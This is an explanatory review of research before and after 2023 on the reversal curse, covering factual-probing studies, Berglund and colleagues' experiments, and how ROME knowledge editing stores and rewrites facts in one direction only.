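# What was known about one-directional knowledge in language models before the reversal curse was named

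## What is the reversal curse, and what would it have meant to predict it?

The reversal curse is a failure of large language models to use a fact in the opposite order from the one in which they learned it. A model that has seen the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" can learn to say who Tereshkova was. But if it has seen the fact only in that order, it does not become able to answer "Who was the first woman to travel to space?" Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2024) named the failure and tested it directly in *The Reversal Curse*, first posted as a preprint in September 2023. By then, other researchers had spent several years studying how such models store facts, and some of their results suggested the same failure. Could a careful reader of that earlier work have predicted the reversal curse, and how confident should that reader have been?

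The reversal curse is usually summarized as the finding that a model trained on "A is B" does not learn "B is A", but it covers more than sentences with the verb "is". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the task by a relation and its inverse, so the reverse of "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" is "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise". Swapping A and B without inverting the relation can produce a falsehood, as when "every dog is a mammal" becomes "every mammal is a dog".

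### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama are autoregressive language models, which compute a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Training adjusts a model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable throughout a very large body of text. In symbols, training lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t in the text. Training on the sentence "A is B" therefore raises the probability of B given A, while answering the reverse question depends on the probability of A given B. Masked language models such as BERT, which figure in much of the earlier research, instead learn to fill in hidden tokens from the text on both sides.

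Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of texts. Researchers use it to put a new fact into a model while controlling the wording, the order and the number of repetitions.

A fact can also reach a model through the prompt, the text a user supplies when asking. Such a fact is "in context", and the model can refer back to its exact words while it answers. The model keeps no copy of its training texts, so a fact from training is available only through whatever change it left in the weights. Out-of-context inference means drawing a conclusion from facts learned in training when none of them are in the prompt. The reversal curse is a failure of this kind of inference, and a model that has it may still reverse the same fact easily when the fact is in the prompt.

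### What Berglund and colleagues did

Outsiders cannot tell in which orders a real fact appeared in a model's training data, so Berglund and colleagues used facts about invented people for their first experiment. These people included Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time", and Uriah Hawthorne, composer of "Abyssal Melodies". Thirty of these facts went into the training set with the name first and thirty with the description first. Another thirty appeared in both orders, to give the model examples of facts that can be reversed. With 30 paraphrases for each fact in each order, the training set contained 3,600 short documents. After fine-tuning, the team tested the model on each one-order fact, using ten wordings that were not in the training set.

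The largest model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters (weights), gave these shares of exactly correct answers:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% looks low because the model had to reproduce a whole description word for word, which is harder than matching a name. The zeros are below the 3.3% that random guessing among thirty names would score. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found the likely reason when they repeated the test with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Their fine-tuned model always favored the names that had come last in its training sentences, whatever description it was given.

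A model that scores zero might still have learned something, since the correct name could have become more probable without becoming the most probable. Berglund and colleagues checked this by comparing the log-probability of the correct name, given the description, with that of a randomly chosen wrong one. They tested four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, with three training runs each. The difference was not statistically significant in any of the twelve runs. Each run used only thirty names, and a single test of that size could miss a slight gain. But in eleven of the twelve runs the correct name was on average a little less probable than the random one, so a hidden gain is unlikely.

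The team also tried to eliminate the failure by varying the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples per weight update), repeating the experiment with Llama-1, and rewriting the data as questions and answers. They enlarged the training set to 100 facts per group and 100 paraphrases per fact, or about 40,000 documents, but the smallest GPT-3 still scored 0.0% in reverse for both groups. These results cover only the training set-ups they tried and, as they acknowledged, can't rule out that another would succeed.

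In another test, the team did no training and instead put each statement into the prompt, after three worked examples, and asked the models to restate it in the other order. Every size of GPT-3 scored 100% in both directions, except the smallest, which scored 96.67% in one direction. The models could reverse a relation given in the prompt, so their failure after training was in retrieving from B a fact they had learned from A.

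The second experiment looked for the same pattern in facts that a model had learned in ordinary training. When asked for the parents of well-known celebrities, GPT-4 named them correctly 79% of the time. The team took the resulting 1,573 child-parent pairs and asked for a child of each parent, repeating each question ten times in case the model named a sibling. GPT-4 named the celebrity for 33% of the pairs (a figure caption in the paper gives 28%). In the best-known case, GPT-4 could identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son.

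Berglund and colleagues offered this as tentative evidence, with good reason. They suspected that GPT-4's training text seldom puts the parent before the celebrity, but nobody outside OpenAI could check. The selection of pairs also favoured the forward question, since a pair entered the list only if GPT-4 had already answered that question correctly. On any list drawn up this way, the reverse question will tend to score worse. The parents are also obscure, and the prompt allowed "I don't know" as an answer and included an example of its use about a little-known person, so GPT-4 may have declined some questions it could have answered. Its 33% success rate on the reverse question is still well above zero, as one would expect if many of these facts occur in both orders somewhere in the training text.

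In the third experiment, the team fine-tuned Llama-1 models of 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters on instructions about how to answer particular questions. Some instructions gave the question before the answer, and others gave the answer first. When asked the questions, the models gave the prescribed answer more than 80% of the time if the instruction had put the question first, and less than 7% of the time if it had put the answer first. Accuracy on the answer-first instructions fluctuated between 0 and 7% throughout training. Even 7% probably overstates what the models had learned, because the answers were related in meaning to the questions, so a model could sometimes be right by giving any familiar answer that fitted.

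### Four claims of rising strength

These results contain several claims, which someone in 2022 or 2023 could have predicted separately:

1. Models recall facts worse in the reverse direction than in the forward direction.
2. A change made to a model in one direction, whether by fine-tuning or by editing a fact, does not fully carry over to the other.
3. Training in one order leaves the reverse question at chance: the right answer becomes no more probable than a random one.
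4. Claim 3 continues to hold with larger models, with many paraphrases, and with other training examples that show both orders.

Someone could have predicted claim 1 without predicting claim 4. They might have reasoned that people write "Tom Cruise's mother" far more often than they write about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, and so expected a forward score of 90% and a reverse score of 60%, with the gap closing as models grow. They would have been right about GPT-4 and the celebrities but badly wrong about Uriah Hawthorne. For a fact that a model has met in only one order and can recall in that order, each claim implies the one before it, so the probability a forecaster assigns should not rise from one claim to the next. Evidence for a weak claim lends some support to the stronger ones, but how much has to be argued case by case.

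The celebrity questions bear almost only on claim 1. The experiment with invented people establishes claim 3 under the conditions tested. Claim 4 rests on variations of that experiment, which used four model sizes, paraphrases, and thirty facts stated in both orders. Claim 4 made the result surprising because writers vary their sentences, so a statement that appears in one order in ordinary text is more likely to appear somewhere in the other order too. A model that had learned this regularity would have raised the probability of "B is A" after training on "A is B", even if all it could do was predict text.

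### How the claims stand in 2026

Predicting the reversal curse deserves credit only if the curse is real, and later tests have largely confirmed it. Lampinen and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on the fictional celebrities and got near-zero accuracy in reverse. When they put the whole data set in the prompt instead, accuracy was almost perfect. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, also got close to 0% in reverse with ordinary next-token training of Gemma-3 4B, a small open Google model. They then tested claim 4 more stringently than the original work had, by training a model from scratch on 20,000 made-up facts, all but 200 of them in both orders. The model still failed on the reverse of those 200, despite having seen thousands of examples of facts being reversed.

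Two results limit claim 3. Lampinen and colleagues built a hierarchy of 110 categories out of nonsense words and found that fine-tuning on it produced some above-chance reversal, perhaps because the answer could be inferred indirectly from other sentences about the same things. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, raised a one-billion-parameter model from near zero to 50% on reversals by adding sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", none of which stated a reversed fact. So ordinary training on isolated facts produces the failure, but calling it a law for every autoregressive model is too strong.

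The result also depends on the form of the test. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six Llama, Vicuna and Mistral chat models on the same invented celebrities. When the training sentences put the name first, the models scored below 4% if they had to supply the name themselves, and between 65% and 78% if they could choose it from four names in the question, where guessing gives 25%. The higher scores may still reflect forward recall, because a model that sees the names can start from each one and recall its description. Two other findings fit this reading. When asked to write down the relevant fact before choosing, models usually began it with a name, and models trained with the description first did no better than guessing.

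For facts that models pick up in ordinary training, the gap between forward and reverse questions has become modest. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A question was forward if it followed the order in which the source text named the two things. Among the facts that GPT-5 could complete in their original context, it answered 82.9% of forward questions and 74% of reverse ones without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning before the answer cut the difference from 9 points to 2. Twelve of the 13 models did worse in reverse, which supports claim 1. The study does not test claim 3, because the models' training data probably included many of the facts in both orders, and *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes the failure to word order and finds that exposure to both orders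 largely removes it. The evidence for claims 3 and 4 still comes from smaller or older models than the leading ones of 2026. Nothing has overturned that evidence for those models, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, still treats the curse as a property of how models store facts from training.

### The cut-off date

Language Log's *The Reversal Curse* (2023), a post on a linguistics blog, dates the preprint to 21 September 2023, so a forecaster may use only what was public before that day. Two days later, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) posted its introduction on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, as *LLMs trained on “A is B” fail to learn “B is A”*. Readers began to call the result unsurprising almost at once, one in the comments on the forum post and another on Language Log on 27 September. The cut-off matters because these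 readers, who may well have been right, already knew the result.

The main earlier works, by the month in which each became public, are these:

- September 2019: Petroni and colleagues, *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, on testing models for stored facts
- December 2020: Geva and colleagues, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, on how a model's layers hold information
- February 2021: Elazar and colleagues, *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, on whether answers survive rewording
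- February 2022: Meng and colleagues, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, on changing single facts inside a model
- April 2023: Geva and colleagues, *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, on the steps by which a model retrieves a fact
- August 2023: Grosse and colleagues, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, on which training texts affect a given answer
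- September 2023: Berglund and colleagues, *Taken Out of Context*, on out-of-context inference

Mikita Balesni and Asa Cooper Stickland came across the reversal failure while working on the last of these. Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2* independently reached a similar result, but it appeared a few days after the cut-off, so a forecaster could not have used it.

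## Did tests of stored knowledge show that models recalled facts in one direction only?

Before September 2023, most evidence about the facts inside language models came from probing, which means testing a trained model without changing its weights. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) set the pattern for later tests with one called LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis). Most of its facts came from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. LAMA presented each fact as a sentence with the object missing, such as "Dante was born in ___", and the model ranked about 21,000 single words as candidates for the blank. The model scored a point if the right word, here Florence, came first.

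Testing a fact in both directions takes two relations. "The capital of France is ___" asks for the city, and "Paris is the capital of ___" asks for the country. A model that completes only one of these may hold the fact in only one direction. Petroni and colleagues blanked out only objects, but noted that a test can also ask for the subject if it includes reverse relations. LAMA's 41 Wikidata relations included both "capital" and "capital of", so the material for a small test of reversal was public from September 2019.

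### Capitals and countries

Petroni and colleagues reported a single average for the two capital relations: 74.5% for BERT-large, 68.0% for BERT-base and 36.5% for Transformer-XL, an autoregressive model. Such an average can conceal that a model recalled facts in only one direction. Transformer-XL would have scored 36.5% if it had named 73% of the cities and none of the countries.

*AutoPrompt* (2020), a paper on generating better prompts automatically, reported the scores for each relation separately. It compared LAMA's handwritten prompts with wordings from an earlier project, LPAQA, and with its own machine-generated prompts, which often read as nonsense. The model was almost certainly BERT-base, because the average of the two scores for handwritten prompts matches the 68.0% above.

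| Prompts | Country given, city wanted | City given, country wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten (LAMA) | 62.2% | 73.9% |
| LPAQA | 62.2% | 59.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 60.6% | 40.2% |

With handwritten prompts, BERT scored 12 points higher when given a city and asked for its country than when asked the reverse, but with AutoPrompt's strings it scored 20 points lower. These results gave no basis for predicting which direction would be weaker, and accuracy was well above zero in both.

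The two columns also cover different facts. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (2021) lists about 700 facts for "capital" and about 230 for "capital of", so at least two thirds of the first group have no counterpart in the second. BERT is unlikely to have been guessing. The paper's control models, which lacked most or all of BERT's pretrained knowledge, got 3 of these 935 facts right, compared with 668 of 977 facts about people's native languages. BERT had learned many capitals in both directions, though from text that must often have stated them in both orders.

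In February 2021, Elazar and colleagues tested whether models give the same answer to paraphrases of a question, but paraphrasing a question does not reverse it. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) lists six "capital of" templates from their collection, including "X is the capital city of Y" and "X, the capital of Y", all of which give the city and leave out the country. That paper deliberately used only templates with the object at the end, but templates with the blank elsewhere would still test the same half of the fact. As Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Elazar and colleagues varied only the words for the relation, so a model could pass their test without being able to reverse any fact. The sensitivity to wording shown in the table was at most a hint that a fact learned from one kind of sentence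 might not be available from a very different one.

### A masked model that learned to reverse

Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020), in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, came much closer to testing whether models recall facts in one direction only. They trained BERT from scratch on invented facts, so they knew exactly which facts it had seen and in which order. Each fact was a string of three made-up symbols that stood for a subject, a relation and an object. The vocabulary had 5,000 entities and 500 relations. Half of the relations followed a rule, and the other half appeared in random facts.

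One set of training texts contained symmetric relations such as "married", where (e, r, f) always comes with (f, r, e). Another contained inverse relations, where (e, r, f) comes with (f, s, e), as "John loves soccer" might come with "soccer thrills John". The team generated 800 pairs of facts for each symmetric relation or pair of inverse relations. BERT was trained on both facts in 90% of the pairs and on only one fact in the other 10%. It then had to produce the missing facts from prompts that did not include the ones it had seen.

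BERT got 98.40% of the held-out symmetric facts and 87.21% of the held-out inverse facts right. At face value, this was the strongest evidence against the reversal curse before it was named. It was out-of-context inference, and it worked because other training examples showed both orders. According to claim 4, such examples do not help.

Kassner and colleagues then found that BERT had learned something cruder than the rule, because it also completed reversed facts as if they were symmetric in nearly every case when their relations were random. Even after they added relations that were visibly not symmetric, BERT recognised only 14.85% of the held-out examples as non-symmetric. For inverse relations, they added facts showing that neither relation in a pair was itself symmetric, and the score on held-out reversals fell from 87% to 17%. So reversal succeeded when nine in ten facts appeared in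 both orders and nothing in the training text showed that order mattered. The team warned that their findings might not hold for much larger training sets.

Even the 87% is little evidence about GPT-type models, because BERT's training includes practice in the reverse direction. When a masked model trains on "John loves soccer", the input is sometimes "___ loves soccer" and the model must fill in "John". An autoregressive model such as GPT-3 is never trained to predict "John" from "soccer" in this sentence, so BERT's success may depend on practice that GPT-3 lacks. The result from Coda-Forno and colleagues fits this explanation, since their from-scratch model failed on held-out reversals even though 99% of its facts appeared in both orders, but the two experiments also differ in other ways.

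Neither high nor low scores carry over reliably from one type of model to the other. *Knowledge-Aware Language Model Pretraining* (2020) explains that LAMA can test models like GPT-2 only on sentences with the blank at the end, and *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) warns that fill-in-the-blank tests can understate how much such models can recall. Petroni and colleagues had left GPT-2 out, partly because OpenAI had not yet released the large version.

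Kassner and colleagues also tested two models trained on ordinary text, BERT-large and the similar RoBERTa-large, and reported the more consistent one for each relation. On capitals, 59 answers agreed with their reverse and one did not. In that case, the model completed "Canada's capital is" with Ottawa, but "Ottawa is the capital of" with Ontario. On shared borders, 152 answers agreed and two did not. The team did not conclude that the models had inferred one direction from the other, because both could have appeared in the training text. A Google search returned 54,800 hits for "Jakarta is the capital of Indonesia" and 1,290 for "Indonesia's capital is Jakarta".

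The results were much worse for the relative size of countries, with 54 consistent answers and 99 inconsistent ones. One model answered both that Brazil is smaller than Russia and that Russia is smaller than Brazil. Kassner and colleagues suspected that sentences of this kind are rarer in the training text, which would fit the idea that models know both directions only when they have read both. But the prompt named both countries and the model only had to choose "larger" or "smaller", so it never had to recall one name from the other.

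### Inverse questions for GPT models

There was little evidence about GPT-type models. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (December 2022) introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, and tested ten autoregressive models from the GPT-3, GPT-Neo and OPT families on it. The set included both "What is the capital of X?" and "What is X the capital of?". But the paper was about how a subject's popularity affects recall, and it sampled the two relations separately, so the questions do not form matched pairs. *DLAMA* (2023), which was about cultural diversity in factual tests, also included questions for both relations.

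The most direct test came out in August 2023, a few weeks before the cut-off. In *Rethinking Language Models as Symbolic Knowledge Graphs*, Mruthyunjaya, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3, GPT-4 and three smaller models on pairs of facts linked by inverse relations. When GPT-4 could complete one fact of a pair, it usually could not complete the other. It got both facts right in 15.3% of the pairs for which it got at least one right. The same figure was 14.7% for GPT-3 and 18.1% for BERT.

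This looks like the reversal curse, and a reader who saw it in August 2023 had a reason to suspect that something was wrong. But a reader cannot tell from the score which of the two facts the model missed. A model that got 80% right in one direction and 12% in the other would score 15% if every pair it got right in the harder direction was also right in the easier one. A model that got about 27% right in each direction, with the two results independent, would score about the same. The choice of relations adds doubt, because Mruthyunjaya and colleagues found inverse relations by a statistical rule, and the example they give, "instance of" paired with "has part", is not a true inverse. BERT's small lead over the GPT models is also uncertain, because GPT-3 scored 23.3% and BERT 17.1% when an answer counted as correct if it was among the model's top three.

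### Tom Cruise's mother and Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son

Berglund and colleagues later reported that GPT-4 names celebrities' parents far more often than it names the celebrities when given their parents. Even if a forecaster had known this in mid-2023, at least three things besides the reversal curse could have produced the gap.

The most obvious alternative explanation for low reverse scores is that some names are rare. "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" starts from a name that appears all over the internet, while "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" starts from one that seldom appears. On PopQA, GPT-3 got 35% of all questions right but only 19% of the 4,000 whose subjects were least popular. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) found the same decline from well-known to obscure subjects in GPT-4 and Llama 2. A model that stored the family tie equally well in both directions might still fail to recognize the mother's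 name when it appeared alone. A larger model might not fix this. On the least popular PopQA questions, GPT-Neo with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, only 4 points below the far larger GPT-3. Reverse scores that stay low as models grow are therefore weak evidence for claim 4 when the names in the questions are rare.

Earlier studies disagreed about whether recall depends on how often the training text mentions a fact's subject or its object. Petroni and colleagues found that BERT recalled facts better when its training text mentioned the object often, but that mentions of the subject made no such difference. If so, "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" should be easier than "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?", because Tom Cruise is the more famous name.

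A question can also have several correct answers. A celebrity has one biological mother, but she may have several children. If she has three and a model has learned all three equally well, it will name the celebrity in a third of its answers while scoring 100% on the forward question. (Berglund and colleagues allowed ten attempts, in which the model would name the celebrity at least once 98% of the time, so this explains little of their gap.) *BEAR* (2024), a later version of LAMA, describes how the original sorted relations by the number of correct answers, from one-to-one relations such as "has capital" to many-to-many ones such as "shares a border with". BERT-large scored 74.5% on one-to-one relations and 24.3% on many-to-many ones. In AutoPrompt's breakdown, handwritten prompts scored 23.6% for "X is part of Y" and 11.1% for "X consists of Y", as one would expect if a thing has more parts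 than wholes it belongs to. LAMA's scoring removed other correct answers from the ranking, but only those listed in its own data.

The third possibility is that the training text puts the celebrity first more often. Suppose 100 sentences put Tom Cruise before his mother and 5 put her before him. If every sentence helped equally in both directions, the model would have 105 sentences to learn from for each question, and the imbalance would create no gap. If a sentence helps only a fifth as much in the opposite direction, the model has the equivalent of 101 sentences for the forward question and 25 for the reverse. A difference of this size could matter a great deal, because in another experiment by Kassner and colleagues, a very small BERT recalled about 80% of the facts it had seen 100 times and almost none of those it had seen fewer than 15 times. Unlike the other two explanations, this one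 requires the model to generalise imperfectly, but it needs only partial transfer from one order to the other, whereas claim 3 is that there is none.

Separating these cases requires knowing how often each order occurs, and the best-known study of training frequency did not record order. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (November 2022) searched the training text of several models for documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The more of these documents there were, the more likely a model was to answer correctly. That count is the same whether the question asks for Dante's birthplace or for a poet born in Florence. If the count were all that mattered, a fact would be about as easy to recall in one direction as in the other, apart from effects such as a question having several correct answers.

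A better test would keep the reverse statements out of the training text. *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?* (2024) did this five months after the cut-off. As its models memorised more facts in the forward direction, their accuracy on the inverse questions barely rose.

### What the probes supported

The probes gave mild support to claim 1, that recall is worse in reverse. Mruthyunjaya and colleagues found that GPT models often recalled one half of a pair but not the other, and the PopQA results gave reason to expect poor recall whenever the reverse question starts from an obscure name. But the ranking of the capital scores depended on the prompt, and nobody had shown that the missing half was usually the one that appears less often in training text.

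Claim 2 concerns what happens after a model is changed, so probing an unchanged model cannot test it. Kassner and colleagues did train a model, and it transferred facts from one order to the other, but it was a masked model trained on many examples in both orders. Testing claims 3 and 4 requires an autoregressive model and facts that appeared in its training data in only one order, and no probe before the cut-off had both. A forecaster who relied only on these probes should have expected a gap between the two directions on ordinary facts, but had little reason to predict a score at chance. The studies also had not shown that a GPT-type model could reverse a fact it had learned in one order, because they had not tested this.

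## What did it mean that edited facts did not carry over to the reverse question?

Unlike probing, knowledge editing can show what happens when a new fact enters the weights. Researchers change a single fact in a trained model, either by altering the weights directly or by a small targeted update, and then ask questions to see which answers have changed. In the best-known example, they edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model wrote fluently about trips to the tower in Rome, but when a prompt mentioned Rome and not the tower, its text did not reflect the edit.

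Edited facts did not carry over to the reverse question, which looks like the reversal curse, and this result was public by the end of 2022. It is less clear whether it was evidence for the curse, because an editing method can fail to reverse a fact for reasons unrelated to how models learn from text. Judging this requires knowing what the edit does to the weights.

### Layers that look things up

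BERT, GPT and Llama are all transformers, a type of neural network that holds a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token of the text. The hidden states pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, the attention part adds information from other tokens, which in an autoregressive model can only be earlier ones. The feed-forward part works on one token at a time and adds information from the weights.

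The feed-forward part turns an input z into the output W₂σ(W₁z), where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices and σ is a function that (roughly) suppresses negative numbers. This output equals the sum σ(f₁·z)p₁ + σ(f₂·z)p₂ + …, where each fᵢ is a row of W₁ and each pᵢ is the corresponding column of W₂. Each row is a pattern, and the more closely the input matches it, the more of the corresponding column goes into the output. In December 2020 Geva and colleagues proposed reading this as a memory, with the patterns as keys and the columns as the values stored under them.

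Lookup in such a memory runs one way. If the hidden state for "Eiffel Tower" matches a key, the layer adds the value stored with that key, which may make "Paris" more probable later on. The layer cannot start from "Paris" and find the keys that lead to it. To answer "Which famous tower stands in Paris?" a model needs a second entry, with a key that matches "Paris" and a value that favors "Eiffel Tower", or an indirect route to the first entry.

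A reader of this work could therefore suspect that a model might store what people think of as one fact as two, one for each direction. Separate storage would not by itself cause the reversal curse, which concerns learning. A model could still answer the reverse question if training on a sentence in one order stored both facts.

### How ROME rewrites an entry

*Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022; "Knowledge" was later changed to "Associations") treated a model's layers as a memory in which facts could be changed one at a time. It called its method Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME.

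They first used a procedure called causal tracing to find where in the model a fact becomes available. For example, GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, completes the prompt "Megan Rapinoe plays the sport of" with "soccer". The team ran this prompt once and recorded every hidden state. They then ran it again with random noise added to the tokens of Rapinoe's name, so the model no longer gave the right answer. During this second run, they restored a recorded hidden state at one token and one layer and measured how much of the probability of "soccer" returned.

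Across 1,000 facts, restoring the state helped most at two places: unsurprisingly, at the end of the prompt, just before the answer, and also at the last token of the subject's name, well before the words about sport. When the team also disabled the feed-forward parts at that token, restoring a state in the lower layers had much less effect, while restoring one in the higher layers still worked. The decisive step therefore seemed to happen in the feed-forward parts of the middle layers. Meng and colleagues proposed that these layers respond to the subject by adding stored information about it, which attention later carries to the end of the prompt. In April 2023, Geva and colleagues added detail to this account, reporting that the layers collect many attributes of the subject and that attention then extracts the one needed for the answer.

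All of this concerned recall from subject to object. Meng and colleagues always gave the model the subject and the relation and looked for the object in its continuation. The place they found in the model is where it looks up the Eiffel Tower to say which city the tower is in. A prompt that begins with Paris would have a different last subject token and a separate lookup.

An edit takes three steps. To make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the team first computes a key, k\*, which represents the tower at the chosen layer. The key is the input vector to the layer's second matrix at the last token of "Eiffel Tower". The team averages this vector over 50 short random texts placed before the name, so that it depends on the name and not on any particular sentence.

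In the second step, the team searches for a value, v\*, without changing any weights yet. This is an output vector that, if the layer produced it at that token, would make the model complete "Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" with "Rome". A penalty keeps the model's completions of "Eiffel Tower is a" close to what they were, so that the model still describes the Eiffel Tower as a tower.

In the third step the team changes one matrix, W, so that it returns v\* when it receives k\*. Of all the matrices that do so, they want the one that does the least damage to the layer's other memories. If K is a matrix whose columns are the other keys and V holds the corresponding values, the new matrix Ŵ should minimize ‖ŴK − V‖ subject to Ŵk\* = v\*. The solution is

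Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Here C = KKᵀ describes how the layer's keys are usually distributed, which the team estimated from Wikipedia text. The vector Λ makes the constraint hold. Substituting k\* and solving gives Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*), the difference between the new value and the old one divided by a single number.

The effect on any other key k follows from the same equation. The layer's output for k changes by

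(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

so every key receives the same change, scaled by how much it overlaps with the key of the Eiffel Tower.

A two-dimensional example shows this. Let C be the identity matrix, so that it drops out, and let the tower's key be (1, 0). In the output, let the first number count toward the word "Paris" and the second toward "Rome". Before the edit, the layer returns (1, 0) for the tower, and the edit should make it return (0, 1). The change is therefore (−1, 1), which lowers Paris and raises Rome. Suppose the key for the city of Rome is (0, 1), at a right angle to the tower's. The two keys have zero overlap, so the edit doesn't change the city's output. If the city's key were instead (0.1, 0.995), which has an overlap of 0.1 with the tower's, its output would change by (−0.1, 0.1), a tenth of the change to the tower's output.

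Even the tenth of the change that leaks to the other key would not help with the reverse question. After the edit, the correct answer to "Which famous tower stands in Rome?" is "Eiffel Tower". But the leaked change points from "Paris" to "Rome", so it makes the model slightly more likely to answer "Rome". The update was not optimized to make "Eiffel Tower" more probable, and more overlap between the two keys would only strengthen the shift toward "Rome".

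The calculation shows that a ROME edit would reverse only by accident. It doesn't prove that an edit can never reverse, because real keys have thousands of dimensions, C is not the identity, and later layers transform this layer's output.

### What a reader could have known about direction, and when

The first version of the paper, from February 2022, gave little sign of this. Meng and colleagues said that a good edit should change related facts to keep the model consistent, and the reverse of the edited fact is surely a related fact, but none of their tests covered it. Their dataset, CounterFact, contained 21,919 false statements, each with prompts for checking the effects of an edit. Every prompt meant to elicit the new fact names its subject. Some of these reword the fact, as in "To visit the Eiffel Tower, book a flight to", and others call for it indirectly, such as a question about where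 to eat lunch near the Eiffel Tower. The remaining prompts check that facts about neighboring subjects, such as the Louvre, have not changed.

ROME did very well on tests of this kind. The team also edited GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower from Berlin, the edited model recommended a train to Rome and gave the length of the journey. In another sample it put the tower across from the Vatican. Meng and colleagues said such an edit differs from a superficial one as knowing a fact differs from merely saying it. A reader who accepted this in early 2022 would, if anything, have expected an edited model to answer the reverse question correctly.

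The current version of the ROME paper calls ROME's edits directional and says that changing a fact in both orders takes two edits. It describes this as a limit of the tool and gives no figures. The passage mentions a follow-up paper from October 2022, so it was written then or later. The limitations section in an earlier revision did not mention direction, only that the team had not studied logical, spatial or numerical knowledge and that edited models tended to invent plausible but false facts.

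Actual examples followed within weeks. In the last months of 2022, independent tests of ROME, mostly on GPT-2, prompted the model with the edited facts in reverse. After an edit placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a prompt that didn't name the tower led to text about the Colosseum, as if no edit had been made. Many other edits gave the same result, without exception. Questions about Paris still led the model to place the Eiffel Tower there, so the location it gave depended on whether the prompt started from the tower or the city.

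These tests were informal, with no count of the facts tried and no measure of whether the right answer had become slightly more probable, which Berglund and colleagues later checked. They cannot distinguish a reverse score of zero from one of 5%. But a pattern with no exceptions over many examples supports the claim that ROME edits rarely reverse, even without detailed statistics.

The next large comparison of editing methods came close to testing the reverse question. In *Editing Large Language Models* (May 2023), Yao, Wang and colleagues argued that rewording a fact is too easy a test, because most rewordings keep the subject and change only a few other words. They proposed measuring "portability", or whether an edit carries over to related content. In the main text of the first version, they did this with questions that take one further step. For example, if an edit has moved the Eiffel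 Tower to Rome, the model should also say that the tower is in Italy. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and the team dropped those that relied on a second fact the model did not already know.

After ROME edits, the model answered more than 50% of these questions correctly on one set of facts and 45% on another, which surprised the team. Most other methods did badly. The result shows that the model could use an edited fact as a premise for a further inference, so the edit had taught it more than a string of words. But every question of this type starts from the subject, so the inference runs in the direction in which ROME wrote the fact, from tower to city to country.

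Before the cut-off, the evidence on reversal was limited to a remark and a collection of examples, with no measurements or counts. Both supported the same conclusion, and nobody had published a contrary result for ROME. Claim 2, that a change made in one direction does not fully carry over to the other, therefore had direct support for at least one way of changing a model.

### Is it the model or the method?

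The failure of ROME's edits to carry over to the reverse question is not evidence for the reversal curse, because it follows from the update equation. ROME finds the model's entry for the Eiffel Tower and changes what is stored there. Suppose a model learned well in both directions, so that training on "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" always created one entry for the tower and another for the city. ROME would fail to reverse facts in this model too, because it writes only one of the two entries. The failure is therefore equally likely whether or not the reversal curse exists.

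Not all of the test results are open to this objection, though. ROME inserted the new fact, that the tower is in Rome, but the old fact, that it is in Paris, came from ordinary training, and the edited model still recalled it whenever the prompt started from Paris.

If the model had used a single record of the Eiffel Tower's location to answer questions from both directions, changing that record should have changed both answers. After the edit, the model should have been less likely to place a famous tower in Paris, but it was not. This suggests that ordinary training had produced two separate records, one for each direction. The finding is about how a model stores facts from text, and ROME only revealed it.

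The reversal curse would be more plausible if a model kept a separate record of a fact for each direction. Ordinary text states a fact about the Eiffel Tower in both orders, so training could have built each record from different sentences. Uriah Hawthorne's one achievement appears in a model's training text in only one order, so there would be no sentences from which to build the second record. Kassner and colleagues had raised the same possibility for capitals.

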